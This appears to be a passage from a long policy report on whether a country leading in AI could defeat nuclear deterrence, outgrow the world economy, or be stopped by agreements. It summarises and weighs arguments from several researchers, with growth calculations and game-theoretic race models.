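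Analysts usually propose four ways AI might overcome these odds: finding hidden weapons, shooting down missiles, disrupting command systems and inventing new weapons. Govind Pimpale, a fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, covers all four in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), a detailed case that AI could succeed. He argues that a disarming attack is physically possible but has been too expensive, and that a leading state could build several huge systems at once if AI made military research and manufacturing much cheaper. His scenario takes place in the mid-2030s and doesn't require superintelligence.

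Submarines are the hardest targets. Seawater blocks radar, the oceans are vast and noisy, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide, as a British and a French missile submarine did in the Atlantic in 2009. AI could combine faint sonar, magnetic and satellite signals that human analysts would miss. Pimpale expects large fleets of satellites to briefly detect submarines, and underwater drones to then follow them.

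A defender has many ways to protect its submarines. On 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy mentioned jamming the sensors and using decoys that play recordings of a submarine. Russia and China also operate their submarines mostly near home, where their own navies can clear away foreign drones. Horowitz (2026) adds in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that watching even a few narrow passages would take so many sensors that batteries and electronics would have to improve along with AI. Fearon reports a colleague's suggestion that Russia could put missile submarines in Lake Baikal, where no foreign navy could follow them.

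The Cold War gives the proponents some support. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the American navy was often good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. The Soviet navy was slow to adapt. A nuclear power can therefore leave a weakness uncorrected for years, though Winter-Levy says the American advantage never came close to making a disarming strike possible.

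States hide mobile launchers, which are large trucks that carry missiles, under bridges and in tunnels. AI could search satellite pictures for them much faster than people can. However, Horowitz points out that a truck may have moved by the time a weapon arrives. Netting and dummy trucks are cheap and would make the search harder.

In peacetime, the attacker might hardly need to search for targets. Pimpale notes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons when they expect no attack. He therefore thinks an unexpected strike is the most feasible kind, since only a handful of submarines at sea would be in unknown locations. The defender can reduce this weakness without advanced technology by keeping more launchers on the road and more submarines at sea.

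### Shooting down the survivors

Missile defence would let an attacker succeed with an imperfect first strike. According to Pimpale, the United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, each with about a 55 percent chance of hitting. If China launched the thirty-one warheads from the earlier example, those interceptors would stop about twenty and let about eleven through. China would also launch decoys, so more warheads would probably get through.

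Pimpale argues that AI could improve missile defence by making interceptors cheaper. Suppose a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. The defender loses any spending contest, because the attacker can always add missiles more cheaply. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 and missiles still cost $1 million, the defender would win. Pimpale thinks a superpower could then afford about 100,000 interceptors in orbit.

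This example needs the price to fall a hundredfold, but the article forecasts a fall of about tenfold, which would only make the two prices equal. Even a tenfold fall is uncertain. Pimpale examines the accounts of the rocket companies Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, where research and administration make up half to two-thirds of spending. Even if AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall only by a factor of two or three.

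Larger savings would have to come from production and parts. Pimpale thinks they could, because most of the price of a specialised part covers its design and testing. A device that satellites use to measure their orientation can cost over $100,000, though its components may cost only a few thousand. This reasoning applies well to rare electronics, but less well to metal, fuel and launches.

The rival could also respond with decoys, which cost far less than missiles, or with missiles that manoeuvre in flight. It could attack the orbiting interceptors or stop relying on ballistic missiles. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to cross an ocean. In October 2025 it tested Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and claimed that it flew 14,000 kilometres. Burevestnik has had several catastrophic failures and is probably still years from deployment. Fearon links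 such projects to Russia's worries about American missile defence, so this kind of countermeasure began before AI was a factor.

### Disrupting command systems

A state could also try to block the order to retaliate. Lalwani says the American system for nuclear warning, decisions and communications consists of more than 150 separate systems, including satellites, radars and command posts. Some are old, and outsiders don't know how many have flaws. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack both the most plausible and the most uncertain way for AI to threaten such systems. Recent models' skill at finding software flaws makes such an attack more credible than it was a few years ago.

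Pimpale doubts that an attacker could take over a warning system outright, but thinks AI could help confuse it or delay a decision. An hour's delay might let the attacker destroy weapons whose crews were still waiting for orders.

The obvious defence is to keep the most important systems off outside networks and to run several different ones in parallel. Some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit. States also prepare for the loss of their leaders. British missile submarines carry a letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens if they conclude that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union developed Perimeter, a system meant to pass on the order to retaliate if the leadership was dead, although Horowitz notes that experts disagree about whether it was ever fully deployed.

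An attacker can't test its malware on the real target without risking discovery. Russia's nuclear doctrine, as revised in 2024, allows nuclear use if an enemy disables infrastructure that Russian nuclear forces need in order to respond. If Russia discovered a long-term intrusion into its command networks, it might therefore launch the attack that the intrusion was meant to prevent.

### New weapons

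AI might also design weapons that weaken deterrence. Pimpale expects missiles to become accurate enough to destroy silos with much smaller warheads. Such an attack might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which could lessen the horror that has helped restrain nuclear powers. Aschenbrenner imagined swarms of tiny drones that slip into a country and sabotage its nuclear forces before anyone notices.

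A nuclear state's best protection against a new weapon is to spread its forces across several kinds of launcher. Precise missiles threaten silos, but not a submarine that nobody has found. Tiny drones might reach a missile truck in a forest but would struggle to reach a submarine in mid-ocean. To disarm Russia, a state would need new weapons against several kinds of target, all ready on the same day.

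Fearon thinks that putting an invention into service also involves thousands of decisions that people disagree about, and that superior intelligence would not remove the disagreement. He may underrate how much of this work AI could take over, since fewer people would need persuading if factories were fully automated. Building and testing the machines would still take time.

### Where sceptics and proponents disagree

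Fearon, Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect nuclear deterrence to survive, and Patell and Guest report that Coates reaches a similar conclusion. Horowitz doubts that AI surveillance will expose submarines and mobile launchers. His article covers AI built for particular tasks and explicitly excludes AGI, so it is weaker evidence about superintelligence.

Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a year or more in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the comparison assumes that such a lead would defeat nuclear deterrence, which is the point in dispute. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also think superintelligence might break nuclear deterrence, but they treat this as a reason for rivals to sabotage any attempt to build it, rather than as a reason for the United States to win the race, as Aschenbrenner does.

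Part of the disagreement is about the size of the lead. Pimpale puts the current American lead over China at seven months and estimates that a state with a sufficient lead would need two to five years to prepare a disarming attack. If the gap stayed at seven months, China would have AI as good as what the United States had at the start of its preparations at least seventeen months before they were finished, and could use it to design countermeasures. Preparing such an attack makes much more sense if the lead keeps growing, which Pimpale thinks could happen once AI contributes heavily to its own development. The fourth premise therefore depends partly on whether AI progress compounds, which is also what believers in an intelligence explosion and sceptics disagree about.

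Winter-Levy describes a race between how fast the leader turns AI into military advantage and how fast its rivals adapt. A constellation of 100,000 interceptors would take years to launch, and everyone would see it. Better analysis of the intelligence a state already collects could take only weeks and stay secret. This may be the strongest case for those who think a lead could defeat deterrence, because the rival wouldn't know that its hidden weapons could be found. The attacker would still have to trust the new analysis without a full test, since it could practise on its own submarines and missile trucks but not against an enemy's attempts at deception.

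Nuclear states have a mixed record of adapting quickly. Russia's new Sarmat missile is more than eight years behind schedule. Russia could load spare warheads onto its existing bombers within days, but submarines would take months and land-based missiles could take years. China has moved faster, roughly doubling its stockpile in about five years and, according to the Pentagon, loading more than 100 missiles into new silos. Sceptics can't assume that every government would respond in time, but many of the simplest responses, such as sending more submarines to sea, don't require a new weapon.

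The two sides also disagree about how much damage leaders would accept. Many academics think a first strike is pointless unless it destroys practically all of the enemy's warheads, because even a few survivors could kill millions. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, a summary of their interview, concludes that even a 95 percent effective attack would leave the stakes unchanged. American policy has long followed damage limitation, the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty.

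The second view is right about the human cost, but that doesn't mean a president would choose to lose two cities. A government facing certain defeat might accept the loss, but one that was already safe and rich would have little reason to. Pimpale suggests that authoritarian governments and countries already at war would tolerate more damage. In the earlier example, a comfortable country needed about a 91 percent chance of success to make a bid for world rule worthwhile. Even 99.9 percent reliability against each of 100 launchers falls just short of that.

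On present evidence, the sceptics have the stronger case if the leading state is ahead by a year or less and its rivals are paying attention. Their case is weaker if the lead lasts many years or a rival has become careless. China's small number of ready warheads makes it more exposed than Russia, so AI could plausibly give the United States an advantage over one nuclear rival without giving it power over the world.

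### Methods nobody can foresee

Proponents can reply that these countermeasures all address methods people have already thought of, and that a superintelligence might find others. Experts can rule out something that is about to happen. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called hopes of getting power from atoms "moonshine", and within about a day Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

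Fearon compares this reply to Calvinball, a game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* in which the players make up the rules as they go. He argues that if AI can do anything that physics allows, nobody can plan for it. Racing to get such powers would also make little sense, because no safeguard could make even one's own government safe to trust with them. He concedes that a few imagined abilities would defeat deterrence, such as an AI's ability to reliably brainwash or blackmail the people who control a country's weapons, though he suspects that nuclear weapons would then be among the smaller worries.

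Some limits apply to any intelligence. If a commander chooses a route by tossing a coin in private, no AI can know the route beforehand. Edward Geist of RAND goes further and argues that no computer could solve some of the problems in a disarming strike. Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far. AI can also help the defender deceive the attacker, who would never know whether it had seen through every trick.

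Fearon's complaint is a fair point about planning, but it doesn't rule out the unknown methods. They deserve some probability, though nobody has a good way to calculate it. Szilard's idea took twelve years and enormous factories to become a bomb. A method that needs new machinery would give rivals some warning, but one that works through software or persuasion might give none. Either way, a president would have to trust a plan that nobody could test.

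### When a false belief is enough

A government that wrongly thinks a rival is close to neutralising its deterrent may still feel it must strike first, as Brundage warns. Leaders might also give in to a threat because they wrongly believe the other side could carry it out, which would give that side some of the benefits of domination without a war. That power would be fragile, because the state that gave in would still have its missiles and could change its mind at any time.

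Horowitz explains how such beliefs can go wrong. People often trust new technologies too much during a period of hype, and some technologies later go through a "trust gap", when people trust them too little. During the hype, one government might wrongly believe that its AI system has found every enemy missile, while the other might panic over a system that doesn't work. During a trust gap, a state could have a working system and never dare to use it.

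Horowitz expects governments that feel sure of their second strike to take fewer risks with AI in nuclear systems. A less confident government may adopt launch on warning, which means firing its missiles when sensors indicate an attack, before any warhead has landed. It may also let lower-ranking officers decide when to fire. Both measures make a disarming attack harder but an accidental war more likely. In 1983 a Soviet warning system indicated incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction instead of an attack.

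As a made-up example, suppose a country has a serious false alarm every five years, and its officers and leaders correctly dismiss 99 in 100. Over twenty years, the chance of at least one mistaken launch is about 4 percent. If shorter decision times mean that they dismiss only 95 in 100, the chance rises to about 19 percent.

China already seems to be moving towards launch on warning, although it still promises never to use nuclear weapons first. The Pentagon says Chinese satellites can detect a long-range missile within 90 seconds of launch and that an alert reaches a command centre within three or four minutes. These changes began before anyone had shown that AI could find China's missiles. They would make a disarming strike harder, but Chinese leaders would have only minutes to decide whether an alarm was real.

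## Whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world

A country that couldn't disarm its nuclear rivals might still leave them far behind economically. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (August 2025), Forethought researcher Tom Davidson concludes that the country leading in AI could eventually produce over 99 percent of world output without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. But he thinks it would need a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He calls the argument speculative, and he doesn't address whether other countries would use force to stop the leading country from pulling ahead.

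### Exponential and superexponential growth

In recent history, economies have mostly grown exponentially, by roughly the same percentage each year. If two countries both grow at 3 percent, the gap between them widens in dollars, but each keeps the same share of their combined output. Growth is superexponential if the percentage itself keeps rising. Davidson expects this after AGI, because a country could then spend its output on AI systems and robots as additional workers, which would produce the output to pay for still more.

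An example with invented numbers shows what this does to a lead. It is an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose each country's output rises at a rate equal to the square of its size, so that a country twice as large adds four times as much and grows twice as fast in percentage terms. An economy that starts at size *s* then reaches *s*/(1 − *s* × *t*) at time *t*. The leader starts at 1 and the follower at 0.5:

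| Time | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's share | Leader's share under equal exponential growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.67 | 75% | 67% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.91 | 92% | 67% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.99 | 99% | 67% |

If the leader initially grew at 3 percent a year, one unit of time would be about 33 years. After 30 years, its growth would have risen to 30 percent a year and its share to 92 percent. Three years later, it would be growing at 300 percent a year and its share would be 99 percent. No real economy could follow the formula to time 1, when output becomes infinite.

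The follower in this example is always 33 years behind. The leader's share rises because more and more growth fits into those 33 years. The same reasoning applies to a lead of a few months. If two economies were identical except that one was seven months ahead, the leader would be less than 2 percent larger at 3 percent annual growth, 50 percent larger if output doubled every year, and 128 times as large if output doubled every month. Davidson's argument therefore depends on both how fast an economy could grow and how long a lead would last.

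### Trade and self-sufficiency

The example treats each country as a closed economy, but real countries trade. The United States produces only about a quarter of world output, so if it stopped trading while other countries traded freely and had the same technology, the rest of the world would outgrow it.

Davidson therefore thinks a country needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world combined. He finds it quite plausible that AI could raise the United States above that threshold, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold around the Industrial Revolution. If American output grew by a similar factor relative to the rest of the world's, the American share would rise to about 70 percent. The comparison is loose, since Britain took four centuries to go from about 1 percent to 8 percent and never came near half.

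The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output, so together they could outgrow the rest of the world. But no single state would then rule the world, and the smaller allies might worry about their own future. For example, if 100 economies were equal in size, 51 could outgrow the other 49, and then 26 of those 51 could outgrow the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold such a bloc together. A single country's government could stop its regions from breaking away.

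No country makes everything it needs, either. The most advanced chips depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML and on factories in Taiwan. Davidson imagines trade ending suddenly and cutting every country's output to a third of its previous level. A country with more than half of world output would keep its share, and if its economy then doubled every year, it would recover in about nineteen months. He expects a gradual separation instead, which would reduce output less. But the losses might be very unequal, and a leading country that lost access to a machine only one foreign company makes could lose more than the countries it was trying to outgrow.

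### The case for explosive growth

No country has ever had the kind of growth this argument requires. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) defines explosive growth as world output rising by more than 30 percent a year, which would double it in under three years.

Economic growth has sped up before. By Davidson's figures, the annual growth rate took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 percent to 0.3 percent, but only a few hundred more to reach 3 percent. A common explanation is that new ideas raised output, which supported more people, who had more ideas. That loop broke in the late nineteenth century, when people in richer countries began to have fewer children. Since then, income per person in the leading economies has grown steadily at about 2 percent a year. AI could restore the loop by supplying researchers and workers without the years it takes to raise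 children.

Davidson judged explosive growth by 2100 "plausible but far from certain". The experts in one survey he examined were much more sceptical, and all of them thought it 90 percent likely that growth per person would average less than 5 percent a year until 2100. However, the survey did not ask them to consider advanced AI.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, put the odds of explosive growth this century at about even. One of their arguments holds even if AI never produces a new idea. If an AI system that replaces one worker costs $15,000, a country that invests a fifth of its income can add such systems fast enough to grow by 30 percent a year. The $15,000 covers chips and electricity for software as efficient as a human brain, but not the robot body that many jobs would need.

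### What could hold growth back

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) objects that extra workers and extra research both bring diminishing returns. Economists have estimated that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years just to keep income per person growing at a constant rate. Demand is also limited, since a pizzeria that gets more efficient as it grows will eventually run out of people who want more pizza. Ideas may not carry over between industries either, as better ways to make pizza may not help anyone make hamburgers. The article predicts that AI will speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, but will not sustain growth of 30 percent a year.

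The newest form of the dispute is about "weak links", essential tasks that AI can't improve much. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarizes both sides. The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti argue that these tasks hold back everything else, while Davidson and colleagues find that runaway growth is still possible if automation spreads through the other tasks fast enough.

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI eliminates 90 of them but can't shorten the last ten, which are spent waiting for a chemical reaction. The project can then run at most ten times as fast. A one-off tenfold gain in output, spread over eight years, would still mean growth of 33 percent a year. If only the leading country had this gain, and it started with a quarter of world output, it would end up with about three-quarters. Weak links like the chemical reaction could therefore prevent a country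 from reaching 99 percent of world output but still allow it to reach a large majority.

Shortages would have a similar effect. Erdil and Besiroglu list land, energy and capital among the things that countries can't accumulate quickly. An AI might design a power station in an afternoon, but someone would still have to build it. AI research has its own bottlenecks, including human labour, data and computing power for experiments, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). If no bottleneck appeared, AI progress could become ten times as fast within about 18 months of full automation, according to an estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). But that estimate covers only AI progress, and the supply of steel and electricity could grow much more slowly.

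Forecasts of growth across the whole economy differ by a factor of more than 200. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) contrasts Aschenbrenner's 30 percent a year or more with an estimate from the economist Daron Acemoglu equivalent to an extra 0.12 percent a year. Acemoglu thinks AI will struggle with tasks that depend heavily on context and have no clear measure of success. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) cites his upper limit for the gain in productivity, 0.66 percent over a decade. That limit looks too low now that AI agents do so much of the engineering in AI laboratories, but software is a small part of the economy and unusually easy to check.

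Productivity figures show only ordinary growth so far. One reason for the delay could be the "productivity J-curve", which *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) describes. Companies must first spend heavily on reorganising themselves around a new technology, and official statistics miss much of that investment. American factories, for example, began using electric motors in the 1880s but got most of the benefit in the 1920s, after changing their layouts.

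The J-curve makes the low figures compatible with a later boom, but people could use it to explain away disappointing figures for decades. The figures are also weak evidence against Davidson, because his argument is about what happens after AI can do nearly all work, including physical work. The case for explosive growth currently rests on economic models and a long historical trend, and both have to be extrapolated far beyond anything economists have observed. A large acceleration seems plausible if AI and robots can replace most workers, but growth that keeps accelerating for years is much more doubtful.

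### Copying the leader's technology

Davidson takes most seriously the objection that other countries could copy the leader's technology. Followers can imitate what the leader had to discover, which is partly how Japan and China grew so fast in the twentieth century. Britain tried to prevent copying during the Industrial Revolution by banning the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Samuel Slater, who had learned the trade in an English mill, left anyway in 1789 and had a cotton mill running in Rhode Island about a year later.

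AI may be even harder to contain. Davidson points out that a chart in OpenAI's announcement of o1, an early reasoning model, helped others reproduce the method. Customers can train their own models on the answers they buy, and engineers can take apart any robot or phone a company sells.

The leader's own companies would also spread the technology for profit. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies could earn a lot by selling abroad, for example by helping a German manufacturer build better robots in Germany. For the United States to outgrow the world, its government would have to block many such sales, even though they would make Americans richer. Davidson thinks this would conflict with American values and commercial interests. He considers it more likely if a small group had seized power in a coup, or if the United States and its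 allies were trying to outgrow authoritarian countries together.

Kokotajlo replied that Davidson overestimates copying, because leaks and reverse engineering happen at human speed. If AI made American progress a hundred times as fast, a German company that took a year to copy a robot would have one that was a century out of date. Automated research would also leak less, because hardly anyone would know the secrets and spies couldn't get jobs in laboratories with no human staff.

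Davidson agreed that spying would decline, but he thinks most technology spreads through sales and publication. He also assumed that the copiers would have powerful AI, which would speed up imitation as well as invention. Kokotajlo assumed that only one country would have superintelligence during the decisive months. Davidson conceded that a country whose AI was six months behind the leader's might then copy too slowly. But he expects an intelligence explosion to slow down eventually, which would let other countries' AI catch up while the leader was still building factories. Kokotajlo accepted that they could nearly catch up if construction took many years. He expects construction to be much faster, and he thinks the leader would sabotage its rivals in the meantime.

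Davidson calculates how fast a single company would have to build to outgrow the rest of the world. In his example, a company with a monopoly on the best AI owns $1 trillion of factories and equipment, and has nine months before its rivals catch up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion, so the company would have to double what it owns every month to overtake it. Davidson expects each doubling to take about a year soon after AGI arrives, and at that rate the company would have only $1.7 trillion when its monopoly ended. He later decided that monthly doubling was more plausible than he had thought, because the company would have much better AI by the end of an intelligence explosion. Even so, Kokotajlo's argument depends on a revolution in manufacturing within months, as well as one in software.

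### How long a lead in AI lasts

The American lead in AI models has been short but persistent. According to Epoch AI, a research group, every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Epoch AI also found that in the first months of 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about four months behind the best closed ones. A government with enough chips can therefore get a strong model by waiting a few months, without doing any of the research.

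Other measures conflict on whether the gap is closing. In April 2026 Stanford University's AI Index put the difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). But The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reported that American government testers judged DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model, to be about eight months behind and thought the gap was widening.

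In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that outscored all but the newest American models. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. But British and American government testers placed it significantly below the latest American models at cyber tasks, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The leading American models took full control of the target system in 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 never did, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

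Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, may explain some of this unevenness. A developer can collect answers about mathematics or ordinary programming, but American companies try to stop their models from answering requests for cyberattacks, so there are fewer of those answers to copy. A follower could therefore match the leader on most public tests and still be far behind in the abilities that matter most in a conflict.

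Attempts to block copying were having some effect by November 2026. Z.AI, another Chinese developer, missed its planned release date for a large new model, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic had become better at preventing distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot expected to take a year or more between major releases, up from six months, if it lost all access to overseas computing power. The Chinese technology company Tencent also said its next model would be late, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026).

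An extra six months would be a long delay for developers who are only about seven months behind. This is the best evidence so far that a leader can slow the spread of AI, but much of it comes from anonymous sources, and the new American rule on overseas computing had been in force for only a week. Z.AI also released a smaller model that month, which it says performs as well as models three or four times the size. The American effort is far from the one Davidson describes, since the government still licenses some advanced chips for sale to China and American companies sell AI worldwide.

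### Models, chips and factories

A country with an excellent model still needs chips to run it. According to 2025 figures, the United States had about five times as much AI computing power as China. Even if both had the same model, for example through an open-weight release, American companies could run about five times as many copies. The American lead in using AI for research could therefore last longer than the lead in models.

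China has the advantage in physical production. According to The Next Web, China installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate and leads in energy infrastructure, while private investment in AI is 23 times as high in the United States. One reason this division may matter is that, in the economic model in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), data and capital accumulation can produce runaway growth together, but not separately. Davidson thinks China could produce more than half of world output if it led in AI, especially if superintelligence required a huge industrial build-up.

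To outgrow the rest of the world, the United States would need to build factories and power stations much faster than it does now, before China obtained comparable AI. A seven-month lead isn't nearly long enough at current rates of construction. It could be enough if robots were building more robots every month, but nobody has shown that they could. A country seems much more likely to gain a large economic advantage over several years than to outgrow the whole world during a short lead.

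### Resources in space

Davidson also argues that a temporary lead could become permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that captured most of the rest would have far more energy than all other countries combined, even after they had copied its technology.

He is unsure whether a country could take much more than its share of these resources. A country with 60 percent of world output might collect only 60 percent of the energy, because others would be launching equipment too. But a country that already had 90 percent of output by other means could claim 90 percent of the energy before its rivals caught up and keep that share afterwards, so space is more useful for preserving dominance than for gaining it.

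Such a project would be visible for years, and rivals might attack before it was finished. Winter-Levy also pointed out to Davidson that nuclear deterrence would still protect those rivals, though Davidson thinks a country with a big enough economic lead would eventually develop the technology to disarm them. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from claiming territory in space but is much less clear about who may use the resources there. A country with 90 percent of world output would also have little to fear from anyone trying to enforce the treaty.

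## Whether rivals could stop the race by agreement or restraint

A state can take over only if its rivals fail to stop it, and they might stop it without using force. The leader and its rivals could agree not to race, or the leader could hold back and convince the others that it will keep doing so. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar bargain despite their hostility. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which lasted thirty years, each agreed to stay almost defenceless against the other's missiles. But they could observe each other's missile defences by satellite, which isn't possible with progress in AI.

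### The race as a prisoner's dilemma

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at RAND, devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950. In the usual story, police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both stay silent than if they both betray. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) uses a simple model to find out when a race to AGI has the same structure.

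In the model, two countries each choose either a baseline pace or an accelerated pace with less attention to safety. Neither knows the other's choice, and exactly one will build AGI first. The first country gets a benefit *A*, and the other gets a smaller benefit *B* from using the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50 percent chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. Whenever either country accelerates, both lose an amount *c*, which represents dangers such as war, misuse and loss of control.

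Accelerating raises a country's chance of being first by 0.5 − *x*, whatever its rival does, for an expected gain of (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If the rival is already accelerating, joining it adds no danger, because both countries already face *c*. If the rival is holding back, accelerating creates that danger, so it is worthwhile only if the expected gain is greater than *c*. When that condition holds, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, and they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

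Suppose that *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3. The gain from accelerating is then 0.2 × 80 = 16. A country's expected payoffs depend on how costly the danger is:

| | If *c* = 10 | If *c* = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | 66 | 46 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |
| It holds back alone | 34 | 14 |

When *c* is 10, both countries accelerate and get 50 each, although they could have had 60. When *c* is 30, each prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. This is a coordination game, and the countries can still end up racing if they distrust each other. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is holding back with a probability above 16/*c*. That threshold is about 53 percent when *c* is 30, and only 10 percent when *c* is 160.

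Verification, which lets each country check what the other is doing, can therefore prevent a race when *c* is 30. It would not prevent one in a single round when *c* is 10, because each country would accelerate even if it knew the other was holding back.

Repetition can change this. In another version of the model, AGI might arrive in any round, and each country holds back until it catches the other accelerating, after which both accelerate permanently. A country that cheats then gains only if AGI arrives before its rival finds out. If *c* is 10 and the countries earn the same from ordinary AI in the meantime, cheating is worthwhile only if the chance of AGI arriving before detection is above 10/16, or 62.5 percent. If AGI had a 20 percent chance of arriving each year, an agreement could survive even if cheating stayed hidden for four years. At 50 percent a year, it could survive one year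 of hidden cheating but not two. A trigger event that made AGI look close could therefore end an agreement that had worked for years.

One assumption in the model favors agreements, because a country that cheats loses its whole head start as soon as its rival responds. In reality, it would keep what it had learned. The model also treats the two countries as identical and in agreement about the dangers, but American and Chinese leaders may see those dangers very differently. Abraham and colleagues suggest relaxing both assumptions in later work.

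Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), is less encouraging about repeated interaction. In its model, the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating, but each would choose to sabotage the other. Adding repeated rounds, "wonder weapons" or pre-emptive strikes makes the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when the model includes dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and misaligned AI. In both RAND models, cooperation depends heavily on how much governments fear the technology itself.

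### When a pause serves each state's own interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, go further and argue that a moratorium on superintelligence could be in each state's own interest. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Their model again has two states, but the danger depends on how carefully the winner worked. A winner that raced has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, based on surveys of AI researchers, while one that paused to make its system safe has no chance. Pausing can therefore reduce the danger even if the rival races, because the state that paused might still win.

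They count a safe win as 1, a safe loss in a winner-takes-all race as 0, and a catastrophe as −*C*. Their formulas show how large *C* must be before a state prefers to pause:

| | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Equal states, winner takes all | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Equal states, loser keeps 30 percent | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Equal states, less certain that speed will decide | 0.8 | 2.2 |
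| Leader with an 88 percent chance of winning | always | 1.4 |
| The leader's rival | 3.6 | 16.4 |

In the first case, both states race if *C* is below 1.6 and both pause if it is above 8.9. Between those values, each state pauses only if it trusts the other to pause. Pausing is more attractive when the prize is smaller or when it is uncertain whether speed will bring victory.

The last two rows give some support to the common objection that pausing alone would help a rival. After the Future of Life Institute called for a ban in October 2025, the American Enterprise Institute replied that a unilateral moratorium would give China an enormous advantage, noting that Alibaba's chief executive had just announced a plan for superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. In the model, the leader pauses and its rival races to overtake it if *C* is between 1.4 and 3.6, but both pause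 if *C* is above 3.6.

Whether a moratorium is realistic depends on how much worse than defeat a government thinks a catastrophe would be. A leader who regards conquest by a rival as no better than extinction would put *C* at 0 and race. Roussel and colleagues think the perceived cost is rising, and cite scientists' warnings, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments founded in 2023 and 2024. But governments have not moved steadily in that direction. Trump revoked President Joe Biden's main order on AI safety on his first day back in office in January 2025. And a poll in which most Americans want superintelligence delayed doesn't show how they would vote if they thought China was about to build it.

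The model exaggerates the benefits of a pause by treating it as perfectly safe. It also assumes that somebody still builds superintelligence after a mutual pause, so each of two equal states has a 50 percent chance of losing. It therefore leaves out a possible benefit of a real moratorium, since a treaty under which nobody built superintelligence would spare both states that risk.

### The Manhattan Trap

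Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. They are responding to Aschenbrenner and others who want the United States to get there first. Their argument has six steps:

1. Superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers.
2. States understand this, act rationally and care most about their own survival.
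3. Rivals would therefore see a project to build it as a threat to their existence, and might attack.
4. A system able to defeat every army would be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it, and a race would make this more likely.
5. The few people who controlled the system would also have a decisive advantage over their own country.
6. Every state should therefore prefer a world in which nobody races.

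Advocates of racing already assume the first two steps. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who accepts these steps must also accept that the dangers are real, but they don't defend the steps.

The third step of the argument covers three ways the United States might avoid an attack. China might not realise how important superintelligence is, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either. The American project might stay secret, but it would need huge data centres and many researchers, which would be hard to hide. Or China might hold off because it expected to win, but that would require a close race, in which the United States had no spare time for safety. Spying creates a similar difficulty, because the United States has no lead if China can steal its model, and China has more reason to attack if it can't.

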